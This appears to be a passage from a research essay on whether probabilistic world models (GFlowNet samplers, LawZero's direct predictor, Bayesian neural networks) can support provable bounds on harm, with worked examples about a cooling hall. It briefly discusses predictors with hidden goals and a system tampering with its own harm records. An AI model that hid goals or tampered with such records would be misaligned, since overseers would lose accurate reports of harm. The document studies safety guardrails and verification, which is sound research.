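- the weight of the larger graph × the backward probability of the arrow × the probability of stopping at the smaller graph
- the weight of the smaller graph × the probability of adding the arrow × the probability of stopping at the larger graph

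For "neither" and "filter only", these are 3 × 1 × 0.4 and 4 × 0.4 × 0.75, both equal to 1.2. With a local condition, finding a good theory may not change the first steps that lead to it until after many training updates. Trajectory balance corrects all the steps of a sequence at once, but its gradients can be noisier.

The sampler can use both logs and experimental results, and a verifier may need both. Suppose a log shows that the pump tends to run fast when the hall is hot. Heat may make the operators speed up the pump, or the motor of a fast pump may overheat the hall. With only these two variables, a graph with the arrow in either direction can fit the log equally well, but the two graphs predict different results when a controller changes the speed. A posterior based on the log alone should keep both graphs, and the verifier should check the policy under both. An experiment that sets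 the pump speed at random can distinguish them.

A graph needs numbers to serve as a world model, because a verifier can't compute a probability of harm from arrows alone. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) trained one network to sample both the graph and its parameters. If the graph has a copy of each variable for every hour, the resulting model can describe how the hall changes over time. Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), covers both the theory and this application. The 2025 work on mode collapse used the same task as a test, with random graphs and simulated data in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus normally distributed noise.

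### A predictor that returns no theory

The nonprofit LawZero is developing a different kind of network, the direct predictor of Bengio and colleagues.

For the hall whose filter may be clean or clogged, an ideal predictor would return only the average probability of failure, 0.0252. An ideal sampler would return the clogged-filter theory one time in ten, and the verifier would find that the policy is unsafe if the filter is clogged. The predictor would reveal this only if somebody thought to ask about the filter.

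The predictor can also use sampling. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain the answer, such as "the filter is clogged". The predictor estimates their probabilities, samples their truth values and averages the resulting answers. This gives people an argument to read, but every probability in it comes from the predictor. A few sampled statements also aren't a world model with transition rules.

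The training data distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X", so the network learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. From this, the paper argues separately for accuracy and for safety.

The accuracy argument assumes that the possible causal models include a correct one, that the data reveal enough about it, and that the network learns the intended meaning of statements. It also assumes that, with more training, the network's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask in deployment. From these assumptions, the paper proves that confident mistakes become rare. For example, the share of questions for which the network returns a probability below 0.01 when the posterior probability is above 0.02 tends to zero. Some such questions may remain after any finite amount of training.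 This is a concern for verification because the questions that matter most for safety may be among the rarest.

The safety argument adds a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if, judged by the true posterior, using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of harm by more than a chosen factor. If the factor is 2, for example, a predictor could raise the probability of harm from 1 percent to about 2 percent without counting as dangerous.

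The main theorem bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion. The proof is a short calculation if we assume that a finite C exists, but nobody can compute C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards harmful consequences, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors.

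They illustrate the second point with a chatbot that would have to harm 100 users over 100 conversation turns each, with the guardrail wrongly approving every turn. If each of these 10,000 errors occurs in 1 percent of predictors, independently of the others, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes them all. They say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure is so small almost entirely because of that assumption. One misconception, such as "flattery never hurts anyone", could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share could then be as high as 1 percent. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

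LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, in its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper reports no experiments. Its theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. A verifier needs a bound on the probability that a policy causes harm, whereas C × R bounds the probability that training went wrong. An honest predictor could still approve a dangerous policy if its data contain no sign that filters clog.

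### How many harmless draws are enough?

With a sampler, engineers can test a policy by repeatedly drawing a theory, simulating the policy in it once, and recording whether harm occurs. If the probability of harm is p, the probability of seeing no harm in N independent draws is (1 − p)ᴺ. To claim with 99 percent confidence that p is below one in a million, they need this probability to be at most 0.01 when p is one in a million, which gives N = ln(100) / 10⁻⁶, or about 4.6 million. If each draw takes a millisecond, the test takes about 77 minutes. If harm occurs once, they need about 6.6 million draws in total to support the same claim.

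The verifier could compute the exact probability of harm in each sampled theory instead of simulating the policy once. This often makes the average much more precise, but the worst case still requires 4.6 million samples, because all the danger may come from a theory that the sampler draws once in a million times and in which harm is certain.

Engineers can test several policies on the same draws if they chose the policies beforehand. For 1,000 policies, about 11.5 million draws are enough for 99 percent confidence in all the results together. But if an optimiser sees the draws and then searches for a policy that passes, engineers need to test that policy on new draws, because it may be harmful only in theories the sampler hasn't drawn.

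All of these figures describe the sampler's own distribution. The network in the earlier example never draws "pump only", a theory with posterior probability 0.1. If a policy is certain to cause harm under this theory and harmless under the other three, the true posterior probability of harm is 0.1. But none of the engineers' 4.6 million draws would show harm, so they would conclude that its probability is below one in a million. To bound the probability under the true posterior, they would have to add the total variation distance between the two distributions, which this test doesn't measure.

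### The cautious harm bound

Even the true posterior gives only an average probability of harm over theories, and harm may be much more likely than that under the theory that describes the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tries to bound the probability of harm under this unknown true theory.

They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, although nobody knows which. The most pessimistic member's estimate of harm is at least as high as the right member's, so it is a safe upper bound. With a long list of theories, this bound stops being useful, because some absurd theory may predict harm with certainty from every action. They therefore multiply each theory's predicted probability of harm by the theory's posterior probability, and use the theory with the highest product.

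Suppose the engineers consider running the overheating hall for another month without repairs. If the pump alone explains the heat, it must be badly worn, so that theory predicts the highest probability of failure:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Filter only | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Pump only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

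The average probability of harm is 0.129. The cautious theory is "both", which gives a bound of 0.3.

The first theorem covers data that are independent draws from the true theory. It assumes that the list of theories is finite or countable, that no two theories are the same distribution, and that the true one has a positive prior probability. With enough data, the true theory then has the highest posterior probability. Call the cautious theory c and the true theory t. From that point on,

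posterior(t) × harm(c) ≥ posterior(c) × harm(c) ≥ posterior(t) × harm(t)

The first inequality holds because t has the highest posterior, and the second because c maximises the product. Dividing by posterior(t) shows that harm(c) is at least harm(t). The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the table, if "pump only" is true, the real probability of harm is 0.5 and the bound of 0.3 is wrong, because the true theory doesn't yet have the highest posterior.

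Data from a system that acts and learns aren't independent draws, so a second theorem drops that assumption. When the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's posterior probability never rises on average. This makes it a supermartingale, so the argument used for the repair fund shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The verifier can therefore choose a number α smaller than that product, keep every theory whose posterior is at least α, and use the highest probability of harm among them as its bound. (The paper's rule compares each theory with the total posterior of itself and all the more probable ones, which keeps at least as many theories.) With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds at all times.

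If the four theories each started with a prior of ¼, and δ is 0.01, then α has to be below 0.0025. All four theories stay on the list, and the bound is 0.5, which is correct whichever of them is true. With a longer list of theories, α can become tiny. Under a prior that halves with each additional bit of description, a true theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so α has to be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. The list may then include theories so strange that the verifier approves nothing. Nobody knows the true theory's prior in advance, because nobody knows which theory is true.

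If the true theory isn't on the list, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with a positive prior give heads a probability of 0.4 or 0.6. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use an example like this to show that the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

The second theorem also helps when the records of harm may be unreliable. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when somebody records it predict the same data until the first recording failure. Until then the data can't distinguish them, so a sufficiently small α keeps both on the list. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, a cautious system can avoid even the first instance of tampering.

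### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the bounds on a simple game. In each of up to 25 rounds, a player chooses one of ten slot machines, each described by ten binary features. A hidden list of ten binary numbers determines which features add to a machine's average reward, and every reward also has random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. A guardrail blocks any machine whose estimated probability of exploding is too high, and the game also ends if it blocks all ten.

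Over 10,000 games, a small α made the guardrail reject nearly everything, so the player rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the player often died. With values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the posterior average, with no consistent advantage. The guardrail that used the bound for independent data was about as conservative as one with a very small α.

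For larger α, the estimates exceeded the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of the overestimates were for fairly safe machines. For machines that would explode with probability 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

Even a guardrail that knew the hidden numbers allowed many deaths when it accepted risks of up to 0.1 per round. At a risk of 0.1 per round, the probability of an explosion within 25 rounds is 0.93. The risk limit for each action must therefore depend on how many actions will follow.

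### Why sampling doesn't find the cautious theory

The game has only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so a computer can check every theory. When there are too many theories to check individually, the verifier has to search for the one that maximises posterior × harm, and a posterior sampler isn't designed for that search.

Suppose one theory has a posterior of one in a million and predicts harm with probability 0.9, while all the others predict harm with probability 10⁻⁷. The product of posterior and harm probability is 9 × 10⁻⁷ for the first theory and at most 10⁻⁷ for any other, so the first is the cautious theory. A perfect posterior sampler draws it once in a million draws on average, and it takes about 4.6 million draws to have a 99 percent chance of seeing it.

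Engineers could train another sampler to draw each theory in proportion to its posterior probability times the probability of harm under that theory. If training succeeds, this sampler draws the dangerous theory about 90 percent of the time. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest sampling at a low temperature, a related technique that concentrates the draws on the theories with the highest weights. But training has to find the dangerous theory before the sampler can assign it a high probability. The probabilities of harm also depend on the action being considered, so the search changes with every action.

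The product for any theory that the sampler draws is also only a lower bound on the maximum, and the verifier has to rule out a higher product among the other theories. In the example, a theory with a posterior below 9 × 10⁻⁷ can't have the highest product, because its probability of harm is at most 1. The verifier could therefore stop once the theories it had examined had a total posterior above 1 − 9 × 10⁻⁷. Computing that total requires Z, which the sampler only estimates. Finding all the theories above the threshold α is no easier, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider it much harder than approximating the posterior.

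### Going through the requirements

Whether a sampled theory has a suitable form depends mainly on the steps the network may take. The causal-graph sampler never produces a loop because a program removes every arrow that would close one. Designers can similarly require at most two arrows into each variable, a finite set of states, or coefficients within a fixed range. Such a rule makes every sampled theory easier to verify, but it may exclude the true theory, which would violate an assumption of the cautious bound.

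The verifier can compare the posterior probabilities of two theories without trusting the network, because their ratio equals the ratio of the theories' weights, which is 3 to 1 for "filter only" and "pump only". The probability that the network draws a given theory is harder to compute, because it is a sum over all the orders in which the theory can be built. A graph with 20 arrows can have up to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Orders that pass through the same partial graph can share computation, and there are about a million partial graphs. If trajectory balance holds, one order is enough. For "both", the forward probabilities along one order multiply to 0.1 and the backward probabilities to ½, so the network draws "both" with probability 0.1 / ½ = 0.2.

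Once the verifier has a theory, it can use all the methods for single world models, but their limits still apply, however well the sampler works.

The Lipschitz constant is also a property of the sampled theory. If a theory predicts that the next temperature is 10 + b × T plus a disturbance, its constant is the size of b. Suppose the posterior for b is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Every theory then has a finite constant, but no single bound holds for all of them. The verifier can analyse the theories in which the size of b is at most 1 and count the remaining probability, about 3 in 10 million, as harm. The sampling network's own Lipschitz constant doesn't limit how abruptly the temperature changes in the theories it draws.

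For composition, the network has to sample the parts of a theory jointly. The earlier log shows that exactly one of two filters is clogged. Separate samplers for the two filters would each draw "clogged" half the time, so both filters would be clogged in a quarter of the draws and neither in another quarter, although the log rules out both cases. Bengio and colleagues leave a similar question open for their direct predictor, which is how the effects of many individually acceptable answers combine. If the effects compound, a hundred answers that each raise the odds of harm by 1 percent together raise them by a factor of about 2.7.

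The last requirement is consistency between answers. Suppose a direct predictor returns 0.04 for "the hall fails by noon" and 0.03 for "the hall fails by one o'clock". The probability of failure between noon and one would then be −0.01, and a proof that used both numbers could reach a false conclusion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution. Probabilities computed exactly from one sampled theory are consistent, because they all come from a single distribution. Averages over a thousand sampled theories are consistent too, provided that the verifier uses the same thousand for every question.

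The table compares what a verifier can get from a single sampled theory, from the network that samples theories, and from the direct predictor.

| Requirement | One sampled theory | The sampling network | Direct predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined semantics | Supplied if the building steps produce only valid models in a formal language | Supplied, as a distribution over theories | Not supplied for English statements |
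| Probability of a given theory | Supplied as a ratio to another theory, if the weights are computable | Supplied if trajectory balance holds on every sequence | Not supplied, beyond an estimate with unknown error |
| Event probabilities | Supplied if the theory's form is tractable | Supplied as estimates with a known sampling error, for its own distribution only | Not supplied, beyond an estimate with unknown error |
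| Sound upper bounds on harm | Supplied if the verifier can bound that theory | Not supplied, beyond a statistical bound for its own distribution | Not supplied |
| Bounded state | Supplied if the building steps enforce it | Not supplied | Not supplied |
| Lipschitz constants of the dynamics | Supplied if the theory's form gives a bound | Not supplied | Not supplied |
| Composition | Supplied if the theory has parts with clear interfaces | Supplied if one network draws all the parts together | Not supplied |
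| Consistency between answers | Supplied if the verifier computes them exactly | Supplied if every answer uses the same draws | Not supplied |

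## Can the sampler's distance from the true posterior be bounded?

A theory with a tiny posterior probability can account for almost all the danger. Suppose the data leave three theories about a cooling hall, and the verifier has computed the probability of harm under each:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clean filter | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dusty filter | 0.099 | 0.0001 |
| Cracked pipe | 0.001 | 0.5 |

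The average probability of harm is 0.099 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.00051. A sampler that never draws the cracked-pipe theory, but draws the other two in the right proportion, gives an average of about 0.00001. The total variation distance between this sampler and the posterior is only 0.001, but its average is about 51 times too low, and taking more draws would not correct it.

### Differences and ratios

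If the total variation distance is at most d, the sampler's probability for any event differs from the posterior probability by at most d. If d is 0.001, the verifier could add it to the sampler's probability of 0.00001 and get 0.00101, a sound upper bound that is about twice the true value. But to certify that the probability of harm is below one in a million, the verifier would need d to be below one in a million, even if the sampler never drew a harmful theory.

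Theorems about samplers often bound the Kullback-Leibler divergence rather than the total variation distance. The divergence is computed by dividing the sampler's probability for each theory by the posterior probability, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging over draws from the sampler. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence. The inequality therefore guarantees a distance of at most 10⁻⁶ only if the divergence is at most 2 × 10⁻¹².

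That figure covers every possible event, but a larger divergence is acceptable if the verifier only has to bound the probability of a rare harm. Merging all outcomes into "harm" and "no harm" can't increase the divergence. If harm has probability 10⁻⁷ under the sampler and 10⁻⁶ under the posterior, the divergence after merging is 6.7 × 10⁻⁷. So if the sampler's probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁷ and the full divergence is below 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, the posterior probability of harm must be below one in a million. This limit on the divergence is over 300,000 times larger than the one from Pinsker's inequality, but still very strict.

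A bound on ratios suits rare events better. If no theory's posterior probability is more than c times its probability under the sampler, the true probability of harm is at most c times the sampler's. Suppose the sampler draws the cracked pipe half as often as it should, and the dusty filter slightly too often. The sampler's probability of harm is then 0.00026 and c is 2, so the bound is 0.00052, which is almost exactly the true probability. To certify that the true probability is below one in a million with c = 2, engineers have to show that the sampler's is below one in two million, which takes about 9.2 million harmless draws instead of 4.6 million. For the sampler that never draws the cracked pipe, c is infinite, so this method gives no useful bound.

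Designers can keep c finite by taking, say, one draw in ten from the prior instead of the network. Then c is at most ten times the largest factor by which the data raise any theory's probability. In the earlier example with four theories and equal priors, the most probable theory rises from 0.25 to 0.4, a factor of 1.6, so c is at most 16 however inaccurate the network is. But if the data raise a detailed theory from one in 10³⁰ to near certainty, the bound is about 10³¹. The method therefore works only when the data change the probabilities fairly little.

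### What a small training loss proves

Both guarantees compare the sampler with the posterior, which the verifier can compute only up to an unknown constant, the total weight Z. An engineer who estimates Z from the flawed sampler's draws misses the cracked pipe's weight and gets 0.999 times the true value, so the sampler's probabilities appear to match the posterior exactly.

The training loss can also stay low despite the error. Suppose a network draws the cracked-pipe theory with probability 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻³. Its trajectory balance loss on that theory is the square of ln(10⁶), about 191. But if training uses the network's own draws, the theory comes up once in a billion draws and adds only 0.0000002 to the average loss.

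*Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can be very close to the posterior in total variation while its loss on one theory is arbitrarily large, so a large loss doesn't prove that the distance is large. The paper also proves that if the two sides of the trajectory balance condition differ by at most a factor of k on every sequence of steps, the total variation distance is at most 1 − 1/k².

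Their condition also implies a bound on ratios. Summing both sides over all sequences shows that the network's estimate of Z is within a factor k of the true value, so each theory's probability is within a factor k². For k = 1.01, the distance could be as large as 0.02, but the sampler's probability of harm is at most about 2 percent below the true value, however rare harm is. This would be enough for a verifier, but the condition has to hold on every sequence, and Lei and colleagues consider checking them all intractable. A local condition that compares neighbouring states leaves fewer cases to check, but its errors multiply. Twenty steps that are each within 1 percent allow a distance of up to 0.33.

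Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, use the average loss instead of the largest. For trajectory balance, combining their theorem with Pinsker's inequality gives

distance ≤ ½ × √(C × M)

M is the average loss over the training sequences, and C measures how poorly training covers the network's errors. Each sequence has a share of the total disagreement between the network and the posterior, and a share of the training data. C is the largest ratio of the first share to the second. In the example, the cracked pipe accounts for half of the disagreement, and the theories that the network draws too often account for the other half. If training reaches the cracked pipe once in a thousand sequences, C is 500. At once in a billion, C is 500 million and the bound is useless, and if training never reaches it, C is infinite.

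Even with C = 500, guaranteeing a distance of 10⁻⁶ requires an average loss below 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. In practice, nobody can calculate C, because it depends on where the network is wrong.

Hu and colleagues also prove how fast training converges. Under their conditions, the average loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, down to a floor set by errors that the network's parameters can't correct. The floor is zero for a model that stores a separate parameter for every choice. If the floor is zero and coverage stays good, the bound on the distance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so reducing it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ takes a million times as many steps. They leave open whether neural networks meet the conditions. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) also derives a required number of samples, which grows with the divergence between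 the training distribution and the target.

Two networks with the same average loss can also be at different distances from the posterior. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) calculate what happens when a balanced network sends too much probability into one branch. In the four-theory example, where the weights add up to 10, adding 1 to the branch that begins with the filter produces a distance between 0.045 and 0.073, depending on how the extra weight divides between "filter only" and "both". In a tree of equally likely theories, errors near the start can increase the distance more than errors near the end.

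An experiment by Lei and colleagues shows how badly training can fail without obvious trouble in the loss. The target distribution covered a four-dimensional grid with 32 positions per side, about a million points, and put nearly all its weight in 16 equal clusters at the corners. A network trained with trajectory balance ended at a total variation distance of about 0.94 from the target, which is what a sampler gets if it draws from only one cluster. The loss had smaller spikes than on an easier grid because the network rarely visited more than one cluster.

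The best method scored 0.33 on the same grid, but most of that may be measurement error. The scores came from 100,000 draws, which is too few to accurately estimate the probabilities of about 65,000 important points. Even a perfect sampler would have scored about 0.31.

### Testing a sampler

A tester can detect a faulty sampler without estimating every probability. Suppose a sampler should draw uniformly from N theories but draws only from half of them, and the tester doesn't know which half. Until some theory appears twice, its draws look like those of a correct sampler. Among k draws there are about k²/2 pairs, and a pair matches with probability 1/N for the correct sampler and 2/N for the faulty one. The tester therefore needs on the order of √N draws. If a theory consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, N is 2¹⁰⁰ and the tester needs on the order of 10¹⁵ draws.

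Testing is harder still if the tester can only draw from the posterior and can't compute its probabilities. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) cites a lower bound for this case on the order of N^(2/3) draws, or about 10²⁰.

Conditional sampling requires far fewer samples. The tester takes one theory from the sampler and one from the correct distribution, then has the sampler draw repeatedly from only those two. In the example with the hidden half, there is about a one-half chance that the second theory is one the sampler never returns. When that happens, the faulty sampler returns the first theory every time, while a correct sampler would return each equally often. A correct sampler would return the first theory ten times in a row with a probability of only about one in a thousand. The test works equally well for a thousand theories or for 2¹⁰⁰.

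Chakraborty and Meel used this idea in 2019 for Barbarik, which tests samplers that are supposed to be uniform. *On Testing of Samplers* (Meel, Pote and Chakraborty, 2020) extended it to arbitrary weights with Barbarik2. Both programs test samplers that take a logical formula and return one of its solutions, so the tester can add constraints until only two solutions remain. In the 2020 paper's experiments, Barbarik2 accepted the samplers that had formal guarantees and rejected the others.

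Barbarik2's cost grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. This ratio is 900 for the three theories about the hall, and it could be astronomical for a realistic posterior. Barbarik3, by Pote and Meel, avoids the problem in three steps:

1. Sort the outcomes into buckets, so that the correct probabilities within a bucket differ by a factor of at most two.
2. Compare how often the sampler and the correct distribution land in each bucket, and reject the sampler if the frequencies differ too much.
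3. Draw pairs from the same bucket and make the sampler choose between them. The two probabilities are similar, so a few choices are enough to detect a large error.

With a chosen confidence, Barbarik3 rejects any sampler whose total variation distance from the correct distribution is above a limit η. It accepts any sampler whose probabilities are all within a small relative error ε of the correct ones, and may accept or reject samplers that fall between these two cases. For n yes-or-no choices, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to n instead of exponentially. In experiments, it needed at least 10 times fewer samples than Barbarik2 for one sampler and 450 times fewer for another.

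The number of queries still rises steeply as η falls, with one term proportional to 1/η⁴ when ε is small. For 100 choices and η = 10⁻⁶, this gives around 10²⁵ queries, ignoring constants and some logarithms. Pote and Meel also cite a lower bound proportional to 1/η², so even an ideal tester of this kind would need trillions of queries. Although these testers can detect a sampler that is 10 percent wrong, they can't certify that a sampler is accurate to one part in a million.

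They also depend on subquery consistency, the assumption that the sampler chooses between two solutions in the same ratio as when it draws from the full set. Meel and colleagues say that nobody knows how to test this assumption.

A GFlowNet doesn't take a formula as input, but the tester may not need one. It can compute the two theories' probabilities from the network's forward probabilities, or estimate them when there are too many orders of steps to add up. It can then check their ratio against the correct one, which is the ratio of the theories' weights. Comparing a given pair is therefore fairly easy, but choosing the pair is hard because one of the theories should come from the posterior. The cracked pipe has a posterior probability of one in a thousand, so it takes about 4,600 draws to have a 99 percent chance of finding it.

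But someone who can draw from the posterior may not need the network at all. Meel and colleagues answer that a correct sampler is usually slow, so it can be worth using once to certify a fast one. That makes sense if the distribution stays the same, but for a world model each new measurement changes the posterior, and the test would have to start again.

### Diagnostics for flow networks

Developers of GFlowNets usually rely on checks that take less computation. *GFlowState* (2026) describes a typical one, which tests whether the log-probabilities of objects in a reference set correlate with their log-weights. Other checks count how many high-weight objects the network has found, or compare the average weight of its draws with the correct average.

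da Silva and colleagues show that some of these checks can be badly misleading. They trained two variants of GFlowNets that provably need not converge to the right distribution. A popular accuracy score gave both variants 100 percent on sets and multisets, while a standard network that had learned the distribution well scored 94 and 81 percent. The score compares average weights and doesn't penalise a sampler for drawing high-weight objects too often.

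Flow consistency in subgraphs is a diagnostic that works on small random subsets of theories. It rescales the network's probabilities and the theories' weights so that each add up to 1 within the subset, computes the total variation distance between them, and averages over many subsets. The normalizing constant Z cancels out, so the diagnostic doesn't require it. On two tasks where the true distance could be computed, the diagnostic's rank correlation with it was 0.99 and 0.90, and the diagnostic was up to a thousand times faster to compute. *Signal from Structure* (2026) has since used it to compare methods on random graphs.

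If the subsets consist of the network's own draws, however, the flawed sampler for the hall gets a perfect score of 0, because its draws never include the cracked pipe. The paper's guarantee requires every subset to have some chance of selection. It also includes a correction for errors concentrated in a few theories. With a million theories and subsets of 100, this correction is 5,000 times the largest error on any subset. An error of 0.001 on a single theory makes it 5, which is more than the maximum possible distance of 1.

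The probabilistic certificate of Lei and colleagues comes closer to what a verifier needs. It requires m sequences that end in draws from the true posterior, and n sequences from the network. If the two sides of the balance condition differ by at most a factor k on all of them, then with confidence 1 − 2α,

distance ≤ k² − 1 + ln(1/α)/m + ln(1/α)/n

The size of the state space doesn't appear in this formula. About 22 million sequences of each kind are enough for 99 percent confidence that the distance is below 10⁻⁶, if the two sides agree to within 0.000025 percent on all of them.

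The m draws from the posterior may again be unavailable. In that case, Lei and colleagues draw from a list of high-weight objects found during training, and the certificate covers only that list. In an RNA experiment, the list held 10,000 of the 268 million possible sequences. The certificate extends to the whole space if the remaining objects have negligible total weight and the estimate of Z is accurate. In the hall example, a list of only the clean and dusty filters has 99.9 percent of the weight but leaves out 98 percent of the harm.

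### Is convergence in the limit enough?

Yoshua Bengio thinks the right goal is a method whose errors shrink with more computation. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he argues that designers can keep improving the approximation by making the network larger and training it for longer, without collecting more data. The system could also continue training when it faces a difficult decision. Dalrymple and colleagues accept estimates that converge this way, especially where nobody can find a proof or define harm formally.

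Bengio distinguishes between missing theories, spurious theories and slightly wrong probabilities. He considers missing theories by far the most serious because the network's own draws don't reveal them. Spurious theories worry him less because he thinks they only add reasons to reject an action. This is right if the system acts on the most alarming plausible theory. But if it averages over theories, spurious theories that predict no harm lower the estimated probability of harm. When they make up half of the draws, the estimate is half what it should be.

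A proof that an estimate converges to the correct value does not bound its error at any particular training step. The estimate could be 0 for the first billion steps and correct from then on. To use the estimate in a proof, a verifier needs a bound on its error when training stops, and none of the results above gives a useful one for a large neural sampler.

Sequential Monte Carlo, an older method, has a similar limitation. It draws many theories from the prior. Then, for each piece of data in turn, it weights the theories by how well they predict that piece and redraws in proportion to the weights. Under standard conditions, its estimates converge to the true posterior as the number of draws grows. But suppose a theory has a prior probability of one in a million, and the data raise this to ½. A run that starts with 10,000 draws has a 99 percent chance of never including the theory. If it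 does miss the theory, it will give it a probability of 0.

With 4.6 million draws, the chance of leaving the theory out at the start is 1 percent. Engineers can calculate this before they run the program because they chose the prior. This isn't a complete error bound, since the program may still discard the theory later if the theory predicts the early data poorly. But no one can calculate even this much for a trained network, where the chance of drawing a theory depends on the whole course of training.

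Some networks also can't converge to the right distribution. da Silva and colleagues give an example with graphs of eight nodes, each linked to three others. The sampler adds one link, and the two possible results have weights 0.1 and 0.9. A common type of graph network can't distinguish the two steps, so it chooses each with probability ½, and the total variation distance stays at 0.4 however long it trains. Showing the network the graph that each step would produce fixes this. A causal graph whose variables have names should avoid this failure, but the example shows that more computation helps only if the network can represent the right distribution.

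Bengio's argument gives engineers a reason to prefer a method that can keep improving, provided that the network is expressive enough and training eventually reaches every theory that matters. Its estimates can still be useful without finite-time bounds, since people often have to decide without a proof. But an estimate with an unknown error can't support a claim such as "below one in a million".

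The two positions are also closer than they first appear. Bengio would prefer a proof that no plausible theory predicts serious harm, but would fall back on a search thorough enough that finding no such theory is reassuring. To reduce the risk of missing theories, he suggests adding a second sampler that explores more widely, and training the network on everything people have written, so that it misses only theories that people have missed too. Engineers can partly check the second suggestion by writing down known faults, such as a cracked pipe, and comparing the probability the network gives each fault with that fault's weight.

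Exploration may be harder to get right. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that a GFlowNet trained with some random exploration may still draw too often from regions it already fits well and misrepresent other probable regions. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024) found that GFlowNets are sensitive to training on sequences they didn't generate themselves, which is what a separate exploring sampler would produce.

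## Can a neural world model be built so that a verifier can bound it?

Bounding a large neural sampler's distance from the posterior seems out of reach for now. Researchers have made more progress on the smaller problem of training a neural world model in a form that lets a verifier bound what happens inside it.

### Boxes of weights

Training a Bayesian neural network produces a probability distribution over its weights, rather than a single value for each weight as in an ordinary network. If the network predicts the next state of a system, each setting of the weights is a theory of how the system behaves, and the distribution is an approximate posterior over these theories. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) uses such a network to compute a lower bound on the probability that a robot reaches a goal without entering an unsafe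 region.

The verifier divides the state space into cells and works backwards from the last step. For each cell, it draws weights from the posterior and widens each draw into a box of similar weights. It then uses interval bound propagation to check whether every network with weights in the box maps every state in the cell to a good state. If so, it counts the posterior probability of that box.

As an example of one step with a single weight b, suppose the next temperature of a hall is 10 + b × T plus noise, where T is the current temperature. The posterior for b is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the noise is within 2 degrees of zero with probability 0.99. The verifier has already shown that a hall between 14 and 30 degrees stays safe for the remaining hours with probability at least 0.95. It now checks a hall between 20 and 28 degrees against a box of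 weights from 0.3 to 0.64. With the noise within 2 degrees, the lowest possible next temperature is 10 + 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 14 and the highest is 10 + 0.64 × 28 + 2 = 29.92, so every weight in the box keeps the hall between 14 and 30 degrees. The box has posterior probability 0.896, so the hall stays safe with probability at least 0.896 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.843.

Boxes work less well when there are many weights. The main network in the paper has one hidden layer of 50 units, or about 550 weights. If the weights were independent and normally distributed, a box extending two standard deviations each way would have a posterior probability of about 6 in a trillion. At four standard deviations the probability would be 0.97, but the box would contain networks so different that their predicted next states might span too wide a range to prove anything.

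Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point mass with two position and two velocity variables, which had to get around obstacles within 50 steps. Computing the bounds took six hours on 90 processor cores. With policies from reinforcement learning, about 80 percent of simulated runs succeeded, but the average lower bound over all cells was only about 0.2. On the layout with the most obstacles, 81 percent of cells had no bound above zero. When they instead chose the action in each cell that gave the highest bound, the average bound rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, and at least 94 percent of simulated runs succeeded. Producing a policy that the verifier could approve was easier than certifying an existing one, as with the supermartingale certificates of Žikelić and colleagues.

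Deeper networks gave looser bounds. The average bound fell from 0.811 with one hidden layer to 0.621 with three, although using more boxes raised the three-layer average to 0.867 for about 1.5 times the computation. The verifier also loses some probability at every step because it excludes the largest disturbances. At the paper's setting, which keeps 99 percent of the noise in each of the four variables, the bound for a starting point 50 steps from the goal can't exceed 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13.

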